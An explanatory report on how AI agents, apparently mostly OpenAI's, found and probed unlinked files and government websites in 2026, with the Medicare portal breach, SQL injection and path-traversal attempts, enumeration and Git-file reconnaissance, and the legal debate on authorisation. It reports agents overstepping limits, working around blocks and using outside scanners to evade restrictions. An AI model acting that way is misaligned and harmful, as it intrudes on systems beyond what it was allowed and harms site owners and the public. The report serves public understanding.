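# AI agents and unlinked public files: when finding a file by guessing its address is a breach

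## How can a file be public when nothing links to it?

An unlinked file is one that a web server sends to anyone who requests its address, even though no public page links to it. Files end up unlinked for ordinary reasons. An office might upload its monthly figures the evening before release and add the link in the morning, or someone might replace a document on a page and forget that the old version is still on the server.

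Until recently, the strangers who found unlinked files by guessing their addresses were people, or scripts that people had written for the purpose. AI agents now guess addresses too. An agent is a program in which a language model chooses each step towards a goal and carries it out with tools such as a web browser. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, acknowledged in its September apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), that its models had accessed Australian government websites "in ways they were not authorised to". Whether opening an unlinked file is unauthorised, and whether it amounts to a breach, are legal questions, but the answers depend heavily on what the program requested, what the server checked, and what the server sent back.

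### What happens when a program requests an address

In the address example.org/reports/march.pdf, the part before the first slash identifies a server, and the rest, the path, identifies something on that server. A browser sends the server a short message that amounts to "get /reports/march.pdf". *HTTP Semantics*, the standard by Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke that defines these messages, calls the thing at the address a resource, because it may be a stored file or something the server assembles from a database on request.

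The server's software looks for something that matches the path. If the site owner has set up an access control, a mechanism that limits who can get a file, the software applies it, for instance by checking for proof of a login. It then sends a response that begins with a three-digit status code. Four of these codes matter here.

| Code | Name | Meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | OK | The request succeeded, and the file follows |
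| 401 | Unauthorized | The request lacks valid login credentials |
| 403 | Forbidden | The server understood the request and refuses it |
| 404 | Not Found | The server found nothing, or will not disclose that something exists |

The HTTP standard deliberately allows a 404 to mean either that a file is missing or that it is hidden. A 403 shows that something is probably at the address, so an owner who wants to hide a forbidden file can send a 404 instead.

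If the owner has set up no access control, the server sends the file with a 200 status code, which means that the request succeeded, whether or not the owner wanted it to. The server normally ignores how the requester got the address. Fielding and colleagues write that a request "can be considered in isolation", without regard to the client's purpose or any expected sequence of steps. A browser may add a line naming the page that held the link, but the line is optional and many programs leave it out, so requests for a clicked address and a guessed one can be identical.

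### Linked, indexed, reachable, intended

Much of the confusion about "public" files comes from treating four properties as one: a public page links to the file, a search engine lists it, strangers can get it, and its owner meant to publish it. Any of these can be true without the others, as some invented but ordinary cases show.

| Example | Linked | Indexed | Publicly reachable | Meant for publication |
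| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Annual report on an agency's home page | Yes | Usually | Yes | Yes |
| Statistics uploaded the evening before release | No | No | Yes | Not yet |
| Staff records behind a login, with a link on the home page | Yes | Login page only | No | No |
| Client folder whose address someone pasted into a public forum | Yes | Perhaps | Yes | No |

A file can appear in search results even if no page on its own site links to it. Google explains to site owners that there is no central registry of web pages, so its software finds addresses through its earlier visits, links on pages it already has, and lists called sitemaps that owners submit. It can therefore index such a file if a sitemap includes it or a page elsewhere links to it. Between 2013 and 2015, Uber customers posted links that let friends follow their expected arrival. Google indexed the links, and the customers'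 exact addresses became searchable. *Gone in Six Characters* (Georgiev and Shmatikov, 2016) recounts the case and adds that Uber responded by making the links expire after 48 hours.

A file left out of a search index can still be open to anyone who has its address. Many sites carry a file named robots.txt, in which the owner lists paths that automated visitors should leave alone. In *Robots Exclusion Protocol*, the standard for such files, Koster, Illyes and colleagues state that the rules "are not a form of access authorization". They also warn that listing a path reveals it, since anyone can read robots.txt. Robots.txt also does not reliably keep a page out of search results. For that, Google's *Robots.txt Introduction and Guide* directs owners to a "noindex" label or a password, and only the password stops a stranger who already has the address.

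Removing a page from circulation once it is public is even harder. In 2025 OpenAI shut down a short-lived feature through which ChatGPT users' conversations had become public, and removed about 50,000 of them. Thousands remained accessible online, according to The Irish Times' *Thousands of ChatGPT conversations accessible online despite efforts to erase them* (2025).

Here, a file is "publicly reachable" if a person can obtain it over the internet without a login, a key or any other proof of permission. Anyone can test this by sending a request. But a stranger has to infer whether the owner intended the file to be public from clues, such as a folder called "drafts" or a release date that has not arrived. Data may have been publicly reachable against the owner's intention on the Australian Medicare statistics portal involved in the 2026 incidents. The government calls the data non-public,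 while Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, reports that the site's archived code directed visitors to an address that required no login.

A file is exposed when strangers can obtain it although its owner did not mean to publish it. A person or program intrudes by getting past an access control, or by making a system do what its owner did not set it up to do for outsiders. An exposed file can sit on a server for years without anyone intruding, or even noticing it.

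### People, crawlers and agents

Most people move around the web by clicking links, but they can also type an address or edit one. For example, they might change 2025 to 2026 in an address to see whether the new edition is out. The server handles the edited address like any other.

A search engine's crawler is more predictable. Koster and colleagues describe crawlers as automated clients, such as the search-engine programs that follow links from page to page to build an index. Google compares its own crawlers to a person browsing, because the crawlers follow the links on the pages they visit. A crawler that works only this way will not find an unlinked file until a link or a sitemap reveals its address.

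An AI agent works in a loop. The model receives a goal and some text, perhaps the contents of a web page, and writes out an action, such as a request for a certain address. Other software executes the action and returns the result to the model, which writes the next action, until the task is finished or the agent reaches a set limit. The address is text that the model produces. The model may copy it from a link on the page, but it doesn't have to unless someone has added a rule requiring it. Before an agent loads a link automatically, OpenAI checks whether that exact address has already appeared on the public web, to prevent the address itself from carrying a user's private information to an outside site. The check is useful because agents can open addresses that no public page has shown them.

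Agents also differ from crawlers in having a task to finish. A crawler that receives a 404 will probably just record the dead link. An agent looking for the March figures may treat the same 404 as a hint that the address is misspelled and try another spelling. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026), the country's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, warns that agents may find shortcuts or loopholes that technically achieve an objective. The person who set the task approved the goal but probably never saw the individual requests. The web's standards allow this. Fielding and colleagues use "user agent" for any program that initiates a request, including those in household appliances and light bulbs, and note that the term does not imply that a human is operating the program.

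### Guessing, and what it costs

Enumeration means requesting many possible names or numbers to learn which ones exist. It is one kind of scanning, which means sending automated requests to a site to learn what it holds or how it is set up. Security testers routinely do both with their clients' consent, and criminals do so without it. *Security Analysis of ChatGPT* (2025) describes the usual tool, a program that quickly requests each name on a prepared list of common folder and file names and records which ones the server has. This works only if the server responds differently to names that exist and names that don't.

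How well it works is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose a statistics office names each report after its month. An outsider does not know which of three spellings the office uses (March, Mar or 03, say) or which of two folders holds the files. Twelve months, three spellings and two folders make

12 × 3 × 2 = 72

possible addresses. Seventy-two requests at most will turn up every report of that year that follows the scheme, and someone who wants a single month needs no more than six.

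Services that create addresses automatically often use a random code instead. A six-character code made from 26 lowercase letters, 26 capitals and ten digits can take 62⁶ values, or about 56.8 billion. Finding one particular file would take about 28 billion guesses on average, but a guesser may not care which file turns up. If there are *N* possible codes and *M* of them lead to live files, each random guess succeeds with probability *M*/*N*. The average number of guesses per hit is then *N*/*M*, which falls as the service adds files. With 100 million live files, it is about 568.

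Longer codes are much harder to guess. A widely used type of identifier contains 122 random bits, so it has 2¹²² (about 5.3 × 10³⁶) possible values. Even with a billion live files, a guesser would need about 5.3 × 10²⁷ attempts on average to find one.

### The short-link study of 2016

Martin Georgiev, an independent researcher, and Vitaly Shmatikov of Cornell Tech tested the six-character case on real services. The services have since changed, so the results are historical, but they still show what guessing can do.

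Microsoft's cloud storage service, OneDrive, gave users a long address for each file or folder they shared. Because long addresses break in emails, it also offered short links, which the link-shortening company bit.ly ran for Microsoft. Each short link ended in a code of six or seven characters and forwarded visitors to the long address. Many users presumably thought these links were private, since they looked random and had been sent only to a colleague or two.

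Georgiev and Shmatikov generated 100 million random six-character codes and looked them up in bit.ly's database from 189 machines. They found that 42,229,055 of the codes (42%) led somewhere. They then tried 100 million seven-character codes, and 29% worked. The extra character barely enlarged the search because bit.ly began nearly all seven-character codes with the digit 1 at that time. A working link therefore took two or three guesses, compared with 568 in the example above. The codes in that example were just as long, but a much smaller share of the possible codes was in use.

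Few of the working links led to cloud storage. In the six-character sample, 19,524 pointed to OneDrive or SkyDrive, its earlier name, about one for every 5,100 guesses. But a single link could expose many files because the long addresses had a predictable structure. From one shared file, the researchers' program could find other shared files in the same account, including files for which the owner had never made a short link. Starting from 2,130 live OneDrive links in the first sample, it reached 227,276 publicly accessible files. From 22,069 links in the second, it reached 1,105,146. About 7% of the accounts had a folder that any visitor could write to, so a stranger could have planted malicious files, which OneDrive would have copied to the owner's computers.

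Some of the long addresses contained a key, a string that grants access to whoever presents it. Such a key can protect a file as long as nobody can guess it. The short link removed that protection, because anyone who guessed its six characters received the long address, including the key.

Google Maps used five-character codes, which allowed even fewer possible addresses. The researchers tried about 64 million codes, and 37.5% worked. Nearly 2.4 million of those led to driving directions, including 12,668 from a home address to a hospital.

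The two bit.ly samples contained 458 links to Google Drive folders. Of those folders, 52 were permission-protected, so guessing the address was not enough to open them.

The category is awkward even for the researchers, who treated the files as reachable but did not take that as permission to read them. They stress that their scanner opened only public addresses on OneDrive and circumvented no access control, and they call everything behind a short link "effectively public". Yet they looked only at metadata, such as file and folder names, because the files might hold sensitive personal data.

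Microsoft's security team replied in August 2015 that sharing by short link appeared to be "by design" and did not warrant a case. Microsoft removed the option in March 2016 and told the researchers that their report had played no part in the decision. Google lengthened its new map codes to 11 or 12 characters within six days of hearing from them. Georgiev and Shmatikov had estimated that ten characters would be enough to make scanning hard, because a guesser would need about 35 million queries to find each live link if there were as many of them as in bit.ly's six-character space.

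Their figures also show how long the earlier examples would take. One simple, unoptimised client could query bit.ly at 2.6 requests a second for long periods. At that rate, the 72 requests for the monthly reports take under half a minute, and guessing six-character codes with 100 million live files finds one about every four minutes. Finding one with ten-character codes takes about five months. With the 122-bit identifier it takes around 6 × 10¹⁹ years, and a million rented machines would still need 6 × 10¹³ years. Renting more machines helps in the middle of the range. The researchers estimated that anyone could have enumerated all of bit.ly's links for about $36,700 in rented computing.

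### Why a language model needs fewer guesses

So far the guesser has had no idea which names are more likely than others. Word lists help a little, since they contain names that have turned up on many sites, but they aren't tailored to the site being searched. In one example, from *Towards Identifying Human Actions, Intent, and Severity of APT Attacks* (2020), experimenters planted a decoy folder called "testlogin" on a web server and invited a professional tester to attack it. The tester reported finding the folder with a standard word-list tool, but the experimenters searched the tool's lists and the name was not on any of them. They concluded that the tool could not have guessed it without a heavily customised list. A different scanning program found the folder at once. A person might well have tried the name too, since it is two everyday words run together.

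A language model guesses addresses more like a person does, because it has learned naming habits from the enormous number of addresses in its training text. *Act as a Honeytoken Generator!* (2024) gives some evidence of this from an earlier generation of models. To make convincing decoys for intruders, the researchers had ChatGPT invent robots.txt files using 210 different prompts, then compared the results with the real files of the 1,000 most visited websites. The generated files resembled the real ones, and the researchers thought this was probably because the real files were in the training data.

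A model's advantage comes partly from knowing general habits and partly from being able to read the site. *The Agent Web Model* (2020), which describes a way to train programs to attack websites, separates links that a visitor can see from implied pointers, such as a comment in a page's code that mentions another file, or a recurring word that may also be the name of a folder. It suggested that language-processing networks could use such clues to propose likely file names, which a general-purpose model can now more or less do without special training.

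Addresses also affect what models do before they see any content. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) varied an address in 14 ways while keeping the page the same. When asked for an innocent summary, four small open-weight models fetched the page more often if the path looked hidden and less often if it looked openly harmful. The effect may not carry over to the large models that run most agents, but it suggests that models treat an address as meaningful text.

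If the site links openly to its January and February reports, both in the same folder and both with the month spelled out, those two examples make one folder and one spelling much more likely than the rest. The list for the whole year shrinks from 72 addresses to 12, and the search for the March report from six requests to one. A script could do the same if a programmer had spotted the pattern and written it in. An agent can spot it while doing some other task. Its single request for the March file won't look like a scan in the server's records, so a site owner who watches for bursts of failed requests wouldn't notice it.

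The advantage disappears when a file's name is properly random, because seeing a thousand such names doesn't help anyone guess the next. The most capable model is no better than the crudest script at guessing 122 random bits, so site owners can protect a file with an unguessable link as long as the address doesn't leak.

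## What did AI agents do on public websites in 2026?

The agents in the best-known incidents of 2026 were looking up fairly dull facts. One was researching Australian spending on medicines. Others were looking for a figure about school counsellors in four American states, or Canadian divorce records from 1905 to 1911. Most of these agents apparently belonged to OpenAI, which was training and testing them at the time. When a website did not provide the information, they tried other addresses and other ways to get it, and in a handful of cases they tried to hack the site.

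Guessing file names was a smaller part of what AI agents did on public websites in 2026 than one might expect. The clearest example is from a climate data site, where the guesses seem to have failed. The incident that caused the most alarm was at the Medicare statistics portal, where an agent did something more intrusive than guessing a file name.

### The Medicare statistics portal

Medicare is Australia's public health insurance scheme. Services Australia, the agency responsible for it, runs the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website where anyone can look up figures such as spending. An OpenAI agent got into the website between 4 and 5 am on 19 June, Canberra time, which was 18 June in the US.

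Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the incident on 24 September, Australian time, while visiting New York. According to the transcript (Prime Minister of Australia, *Press conference*, 2026), OpenAI's researchers had set an internal model to use the internet to research public spending on medicine. The model ran into repeated "blocks", tried other ways to get the information, and eventually gained unauthorised access to parts of the portal. It obtained both public and non-public information. Services Australia had also advised that the agent wrote files to the server.

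Albanese did not explain what the blocks were. They might have been login pages or 403 refusals, but they might also have been missing pages, forms that rejected the agent's input, or limits on how many requests a visitor could send. Only some of these would show that Services Australia had decided to keep outsiders away from the data.

OpenAI's security team gave a more technical account in the notice it emailed to Services Australia on 10 September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) quotes the notice in a timeline based on almost 100 pages of correspondence tabled in parliament. The team wrote that a model had got the server to follow commands that it submitted through the reporting interface open to the public, and that it had not needed a login to do so. The model then read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small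 test file and read it back. The team found no evidence that the model had reached patient-level records, personal information or credentials, deleted data, or set up continuing access.

A reporting interface normally passes a visitor's choices, such as a year and a state, to a program on the server, which sends back a table. With a flaw of the kind OpenAI described, the server treats part of the visitor's input as a command, so the visitor can run their own commands within whatever limits the server's software imposes.

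Opening an unlinked file takes only an ordinary request. But if OpenAI's description is right, the Medicare portal's server did something its owner had not set it up to do for outsiders.

The list of files also matters, because an agent that can get a list doesn't need to guess. *OpenAI智能体擅自访问医保数据 澳政府将调查* (王, 2026), a Chinese-language report by Xinhua's Wang Jialin, includes a further statement from OpenAI that the accessed information included aggregated health statistics and internal file names. Their inclusion is consistent with a file listing. Nothing in the notice or the statement suggests that the agent found files on the Medicare portal by guessing their names.

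The most detailed account of what the agent did with the vulnerability in June is still OpenAI's, though OpenAI had little reason to exaggerate what its model had done. Services Australia's cybersecurity team confirmed on 15 September that the vulnerability existed, with help from its penetration testers, who attack a system at its owner's request to find its weaknesses. Their test couldn't confirm what the agent had done in June. Albanese also announced a forensic investigation, aided by the Australian Signals Directorate.

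Martin found that the portal's archived code sent visitors to an address with no login, which weakens the idea that the agent bypassed one. This is consistent with the notice, which also describes the agent using a public interface without a password. A site's owner can allow public access without intending to let visitors run commands.

Officials and the company differ on the details. OpenAI mentioned one small test file, while Albanese spoke of "files". Richard Marles, who was acting prime minister while Albanese was away, told reporters that the impact was "relatively minor" and that the system had not been compromised in any way, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026). This is hard to reconcile with an outsider running commands on the server, unless by "compromised" he meant lasting damage. Albanese made the narrower claim that there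 was no evidence of a broader compromise of the Services Australia network. Everyone describes the data as aggregated statistics, and nobody has reported that the agent obtained a patient's records.

The agent was internal to OpenAI and lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after a retrospective review of what it called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". OpenAI told Services Australia about a month later.

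### The Australian Institute of Health and Welfare

According to Information Age, the agent first tried and failed to get non-public medical data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare (AIHW), a government agency that publishes health statistics. It then turned to the Medicare portal.

Two groups of outside researchers have also described agents' activity on AIHW's site, using public traces that the agents left on other websites. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), published by the AI research organisation Transluce, reports attempts to hack the part of the site that serves interactive charts. The agents tried only a few attacks, and the researchers saw no evidence that any worked.

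*Rogue Agents Investigation* (Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues, 2026), a study by the firm Asymmetric Security, found that agents reached the pre-production system of the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare (AIHW) and that some of their requests returned data. A pre-production system is a version of a website where staff test changes before the public sees them. In one case, an agent's program downloaded a workbook of monthly prescription figures from the Pharmaceutical Benefits Scheme, through which the government subsidises medicines, and calculated averages from it. As far as the researchers know, all of the data was already publicly available.

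The dates in these accounts don't quite match. Cable and colleagues date the hacking attempts to 20 and 21 June, a day or two after an agent had supposedly given up on AIHW and moved to the Medicare portal. Perhaps one agent returned, or several agents were working on similar questions. A message that Majid and colleagues reproduce makes the second explanation more likely. On 21 June, an account called ResearchHelperY posted on a public wiki, asking for exact prescription figures for local government areas in Victoria and for the parameter names that AIHW's charts use. These names are the labels in an address that specify which figures the server should send. An agent without them would have to work them out or guess them.

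Sources also disagree about what the agents were looking for. Information Age describes the target at AIHW as non-public data, whereas the outside researchers describe searches for ordinary published statistics. Both could be right if an agent looked for published figures in places the public doesn't normally visit, such as the pre-production system.

The workbook may have been unlinked on that system, whose address begins with "pp" where the public site's begins with "www". An agent could have guessed such a short abbreviation, or it could have seen the address in a page's code, a search result or another agent's notes. It isn't clear which happened. The agent's program got the workbook without any sign of a login, so AIHW apparently didn't require one and the file was publicly reachable at that address. The same figures were also openly available elsewhere.

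### Three state bodies

The affair also involved the New South Wales Bureau of Crime Statistics and Research, Victoria's health department, and a fire data application belonging to the NSW national parks service. Much less is known about these cases.

OpenAI's statement, as 王 reports it, refers to them only generally if at all. It says the company's models accessed several government websites while looking up material about Australia and behaved in unintended ways. It does not specify which sites the aggregated health statistics and internal file names came from. The health statistics could have come from Victoria's health department, but a crime statistics bureau or a fire application would be a strange source for them.

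The record does not show whether any file at these three bodies was unlinked, or whether an agent reached one by guessing its name. Server logs would help, because they normally list each address a visitor requested and the status code the server returned. A run of 404s (not found) on similar names followed by a 200 (success) would suggest guessing, but a lone 200 would be weak evidence either way. To tell a guessed address from a clicked one, someone would need to compare the log with OpenAI's record of what the agent had read beforehand.

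### How many Australian sites did agents breach?

On 24 September, Marles called three of the interactions normal access to public information. If he is right, the agents did roughly what any visitor to those sites does, and it is wrong to call those three visits breaches.

News reports often counted more sites as breached. The headline of SBS News' *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (2026) refers to several sites. Pearlman (2026) also used the plural in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, when Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, appeared before a parliamentary committee in Sydney on 6 October. iTnews' *Australian Medicare data portal "infiltrated" by OpenAI agent* refers to only one site and puts "infiltrated" in quotation marks.

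In his opening statement, Albanese said that agents had "infiltrated" a single website and that investigators were still finding out which other government systems were affected. On the day of his announcement, Cable and colleagues summarised it as a disclosure that agents had infiltrated several government websites. A count could grow this way, if systems that were only possibly affected are reported as infiltrated within hours.

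Like journalists and researchers, OpenAI used the plural in its apology of 28 September, acknowledging unauthorised access to "websites". At first sight, the company was admitting to more than the acting prime minister had accused it of.

The two statements could both be true. Five Australian sites have been mentioned, so if Marles's three are among them, two remain, which is enough to fit OpenAI's use of the plural. One of the two must be the Medicare portal. The other is most likely AIHW, because agents tried to hack it and also reached its pre-production system. But neither of those is a breach in any strong sense, since the hacking apparently failed and the pre-production data was apparently public.

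The number of cases depends on what one counts. The Medicare portal is the only case with good evidence that an agent made a government server misbehave and obtained non-public material as a result. If failed attacks count, AIHW is a second case. The total reaches five only if it includes every visit that has attracted official or press attention, including those Marles considered ordinary.

Most of these descriptions date from the first two weeks, and the government has since carried out a rapid review. The Australian Defence Ministers' website lists two interviews on 11 November in which Marles discussed the review, so official findings may now confirm or correct his earlier description. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that OpenAI conceded to the parliamentary committee that its initial responses "fell short", but this concerns how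 the company reacted and doesn't help establish the count.

### Thirty thousand scans on a security website

The Australian cases were part of a longer run of agent activity that Cable and colleagues traced through urlquery.net, a service for checking suspicious links. It opens a submitted link, records what happens, and keeps reports that anyone can search. Agents had been using outside services like this one to reach parts of the web that their own tools could not.

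The researchers identified about 30,000 scans between November 2025 and September 2026 that potentially came from agents. Their stronger evidence begins on 6 March 2026, when an agent tried to retrieve Thai drug-enforcement statistics and turned to more elaborate methods as each simpler one failed. Thousands of similar requests followed from mid-April, and there are signs of activity as late as 16 September. The weaker evidence, from November, consists of bursts of simpler requests for Thai government data and historical theme park statistics.

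This puts the activity at least two months before other agent incidents that were already known, such as the attacks on RubyGems, which distributes software written in the Ruby language, and on Hugging Face, where people share AI models. Cable and colleagues suggest that the agents may have learned the behaviour over one or more training runs, first using the scanning service just to look things up and later using it to get around limits. They say only that the evidence is consistent with this idea. The change might equally reflect harder tasks or different models, and the scans alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

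The scans contained three hacking attempts, against AIHW, Data USA (a site that presents American public statistics) and the University of New Mexico's digital library. All three began with routine requests for data. At the university, the agents tried SQL injection, which means putting database code into a field meant for an ordinary value in the hope that the database will run it. They also tried path traversal, which means requesting an address that points outside the folder the website is supposed to serve.

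Path traversal works only if the server fails to keep visitors inside the folder it is meant to share. Guessing the name of an unlinked file doesn't require that failure, because the file is already in that folder. In both cases, the visitor just sends an address.

None of the three attempts seems to have succeeded, but Cable and colleagues warn that some scans on urlquery.net are private and that agents could have used other routes. Their search of the scans did miss a case in which an agent had already succeeded, on the Medicare portal in June. OpenAI found that case by reviewing its own records.

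### More than 200,000 requests to an education site

A week later the same group published further findings in *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026). The main new source is Arquivo.pt, a Portuguese web archive that can fetch a page on request and save a copy. The saved copies show what agents had asked it to fetch.

On 17 June, agents made more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education site that publishes civil rights data about schools. That averages more than two requests a second over a full day, about the pace of the simple client that Georgiev and Shmatikov used to look up short links.

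The agents seem to have been answering one question from DeepSearchQA, a set of difficult web search questions that Google published for testing AI systems. The question asks whether South Carolina, North Carolina, Georgia or Virginia had the most full-time school counsellors for each student reported as a victim of race-related harassment or bullying in the 2017–2018 school year.

The site uses numbers to identify years, measures and states. For example, the 2017–2018 year is number 9, and the measure for victims of race-based bullying is number 130. A person would probably choose these from a menu and never see the numbers. The agents put the numbers directly into addresses, and often found the one for the right year by trying numbers in order. This was enumeration, but each successful guess returned statistics that the department had already published.

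An agent, or several together, then spent 40 seconds trying unusual state numbers, including 0, −1, 99 and 999, and also left the number blank. A basic SQL injection followed, adding a condition that is always true. A badly built site might have responded with records for every state, but this one apparently did not. Cable and colleagues say they can't tell what the unusual numbers were for without seeing the agents' reasoning. They may have been a search for a code meaning "all states", or preparation for the injection. In a log, the requests would look much alike, with the same address and field, and only the value after "state" changing.

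The department told reporters that it had seen no impact on its services. More than 10,000 of the requests, about one in twenty, carried a tag beginning with "oai". Almost all of these used the three kinds of number needed for the DeepSearchQA question. The tag points to OpenAI, but anyone writing an address can add any tag to it, so the tag is weaker evidence than a match with OpenAI's own logs would be.

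Agents also sent 899 requests to Library and Archives Canada, on 28 May and 9 June, while looking for the divorce records. Thirteen of them carried attacks, apparently without success. Across the two studies, the strength of the link to OpenAI varies a good deal:

| Target of attempted hacking | Date in 2026 | Link to OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| University of New Mexico | 25–26 May | No direct link |
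| Data USA | 28 May | Linked to a group of agents that OpenAI has confirmed as its own |
| Library and Archives Canada | 28 May and 9 June | Similar tactics, but no confident attribution |
| US Department of Education | 17 June | Some requests tagged "oai" |
| AIHW | 20–21 June | Linked to the same group as Data USA |

When Cable and colleagues do make a direct link, they base it on shared targets, tactics and timing. This is reasonable evidence, particularly because OpenAI has confirmed that the wider group was its own, but it does not rule out another company's agents working on the same public test questions.

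Most of what the second study describes falls short of hacking. Agents probed sites belonging to the White House, the Departments of War, Justice and Commerce, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the Securities and Exchange Commission, and agencies in five states. They often used the sites in ways the owners had not intended, and sometimes broke explicit usage policies. Cable and colleagues have so far found no case in this data in which agents obtained information that was not already public.

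### Test sites and guessed file names

Majid and colleagues found that agents had probed a broad set of websites between March and September, including those of the International Energy Agency and the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group. They spent 48 hours on the investigation and used only publicly available data.

The researchers saw similar activity to that at AIHW's test site on test sites belonging to Data USA, the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (a health statistics centre in Seattle), and UNCTAD, the United Nations' trade and development body. In the earliest dated case, on 23 April, Arquivo.pt saved a request for a report's description from a development version of UNCTAD's statistics portal. Since the agents were researching trade figures, they may have treated the development version as just another place to look.

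Test sites raise the problem of unlinked files on a larger scale, because an owner can leave an entire copy of a website open to strangers without meaning them to visit. An outsider can't tell from the address alone whether the copy holds nothing new, as seems to have been true here, or something unpublished, such as next month's figures.

On 19 June, agents tried guessed file names on Climate Reanalyzer, a website that offers climate data and charts. They asked for two files belonging to Git, a program that developers use to track changes to their code, and for a backup copy of one of the site's scripts. Git keeps its records in a folder that has the same name in nearly every project. If a developer copies a whole project onto a web server, that folder may be copied too, and strangers may be able to read the site's code and sometimes its passwords. Backup copies end up on servers in much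 the same way, usually under the original name with a short ending added.

Site owners have no reason to link to such files, so any on a web server are nearly always unlinked and seldom meant for outsiders. They are also among the easiest unlinked files to guess. Finding the March report in the earlier example takes up to six requests, but checking for a Git file takes only one because its name is standard.

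The agents requested Git records and a backup script, which contain no temperatures or rainfall figures but would show how the site's own program fetches its data. The agents may have wanted these files because they couldn't get the data through the normal page. Majid and colleagues describe the requests as attacker reconnaissance, which is a fair description of the technique whatever the agents' goal was.

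Majid and colleagues found no evidence that the Climate Reanalyzer requests succeeded. They could not rule out that agents had reached sensitive data somewhere, because records of some of the agents' tactics had been erased or could not be opened by outsiders.

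## When has a guessed address led to restricted data?

Some people would say never. On this view, a server that hands a file to anyone who asks has not restricted it, and an agent that guesses the file's address does no more than a visitor who clicks a link. Australian criminal law has its own definition of restricted data, which depends on an access control system, but the argument doesn't rest on any one statute. It has three steps:

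1. The server answers anyone who asks for the file.
2. An owner who lets a server answer without conditions has given everyone permission.
3. So a stranger who guesses the address has permission, and the file is not restricted.

In *Norms of Computer Trespass* (2016), the American law professor Orin Kerr argues that the owner of a web server takes the risk that someone will find an address, even one that is hard to guess. He was writing about the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against accessing a computer without authorisation. He compares the owner to a trader who sets up a stall at a public fair and cannot then complain that people look at the goods. He also dislikes the alternative, in which a person could be arrested for opening an address the owner didn't want them to visit. According to the blog Ride the Lightning, Kerr represented Andrew Auernheimer, who was appealing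 against a conviction over guessed addresses.

### Does an answer amount to permission?

The first step, that the server answers anyone who sends the right request, is true by definition for an unlinked public file. But it is also true in cases nobody wants to defend. If OpenAI's notice is accurate, the Medicare portal's server would have carried out correctly formatted instructions from anyone. If answering anyone amounts to permission, the agent had permission to read the portal's program files and write one of its own.

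Grimmelmann (2016), in *Consenting to Computer Use*, puts the objection more generally. If a computer "consents" whenever it does what a user tells it to, every use is authorised, including a stranger reading the emails on a laptop left open in a café. Defendants in two earlier cases involving simpler machines tried this defence and lost. In an English case of 1887, the defendants had fed worthless bits of metal into a cigarette machine that took pennies. In an Australian case of 1986, a bank customer who had closed his account withdrew cash from a machine that he knew would still pay out, and argued that the machine had consented.

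Grimmelmann argues that permission comes from the owner, and that a machine's behaviour matters only as evidence of what the owner allows. It is often very good evidence. Someone who builds a website where people can enter a postcode to find out whether they need an umbrella has implicitly invited the public to do so. But a misconfigured server can mislead visitors about what its owner wants.

Defenders of the argument can fairly reply that a visitor sees only the server's response and has no practical way to check what the owner intended, whereas the owner can put a login in front of the file. They can add that if an owner's private wishes could override the response, nobody could safely open anything. The web also depends on people being able to open files without asking first. Opening one news page can make a browser request dozens of images and scripts, and readers don't ask the publisher's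 permission for them. Grimmelmann himself warns that owners may change their minds later. An agency that has embarrassed itself by uploading a report early, for example, has a reason to call the report "non-public" afterwards.

This rules out any rule based on the owner's secret wishes, but the second step still fails, because visitors sometimes know what the owner wants. A journalist who finds the budget papers at a guessed address the night before the budget speech can tell that they aren't meant to be public yet. An unconditional answer is better treated as strong evidence of permission that other evidence can outweigh. The main disagreement is over what other evidence should count.

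### Four tests

One test is whether the requester got past a technical barrier. In Kerr's version, only authentication counts, meaning a check, usually a password, that the requester has a right to the data. He calls weaker measures speed bumps, including hidden addresses, terms of use, and blocks on particular IP addresses (the numbers that identify devices on the internet). He also includes CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to screen out automated visitors, though he considers them a close case. One of his reasons is that a bot's request is ultimately made by the person who ran it. That reasoning fits a ticket-buying script better than an agent that came up with the address itself.

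This test is appealing because owners know how to restrict access and visitors can tell when it is restricted. Sacharoff (2020), in *Criminal Trespass and Computer Crime*, argues that a test based on code is vague, and Kerr says the same of his own earlier version, which covered any circumvention of a restriction written in code. Authentication is a clearer test, but it is harder to apply to long random addresses. After a user logs in, many sites give the browser a session cookie, a long number that it sends back with later requests to keep the user logged in. Kerr treats the cookie as a password and the hard-to-guess address as public, and admits that the difference depends on social understanding rather than technology. He also says that computers easily find even complicated addresses, which was true of the serial numbers he was discussing but is false of an address with 122 random bits.

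Few scholars would let an owner's private intention about publishing a file settle whether guessing its address was a breach. Goldfoot and Bamzai come fairly close to an owner-centred view in *A Trespass Framework for the Crime of Hacking*. They argue that authorisation should mean the same for computers as it does in the criminal law of physical trespass, where the owner's permission usually makes entry lawful.

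US judge Charles Breyer also gave weight to the owner's wishes in a 2013 dispute between Craigslist, a site for classified advertisements, and 3Taps, a company that copied them. Craigslist told 3Taps by letter to stop and blocked its IP addresses, but 3Taps switched to new ones. Breyer ruled that the access was unauthorised because the block, however easy to evade, was a clear signal from the owner. Kerr says Breyer was wrong, and that evading such a block is no worse than bending your neck to see past someone. But even Breyer relied on what Craigslist had told 3Taps, and the owner of an unlinked file has usually told outsiders nothing.

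Grimmelmann looks at what a reasonable user would think the owner allows. If the owner of a mail server secretly wants it to carry only cheerful messages, someone who sends a gloomy one has done nothing wrong. The journalist with the budget papers has no such defense, because a reasonable user would have known that the owner didn't allow access. Grimmelmann's approach seems the best version of the owner test, although it is less predictable than asking whether a file requires a login, since reasonable people will disagree about some files.

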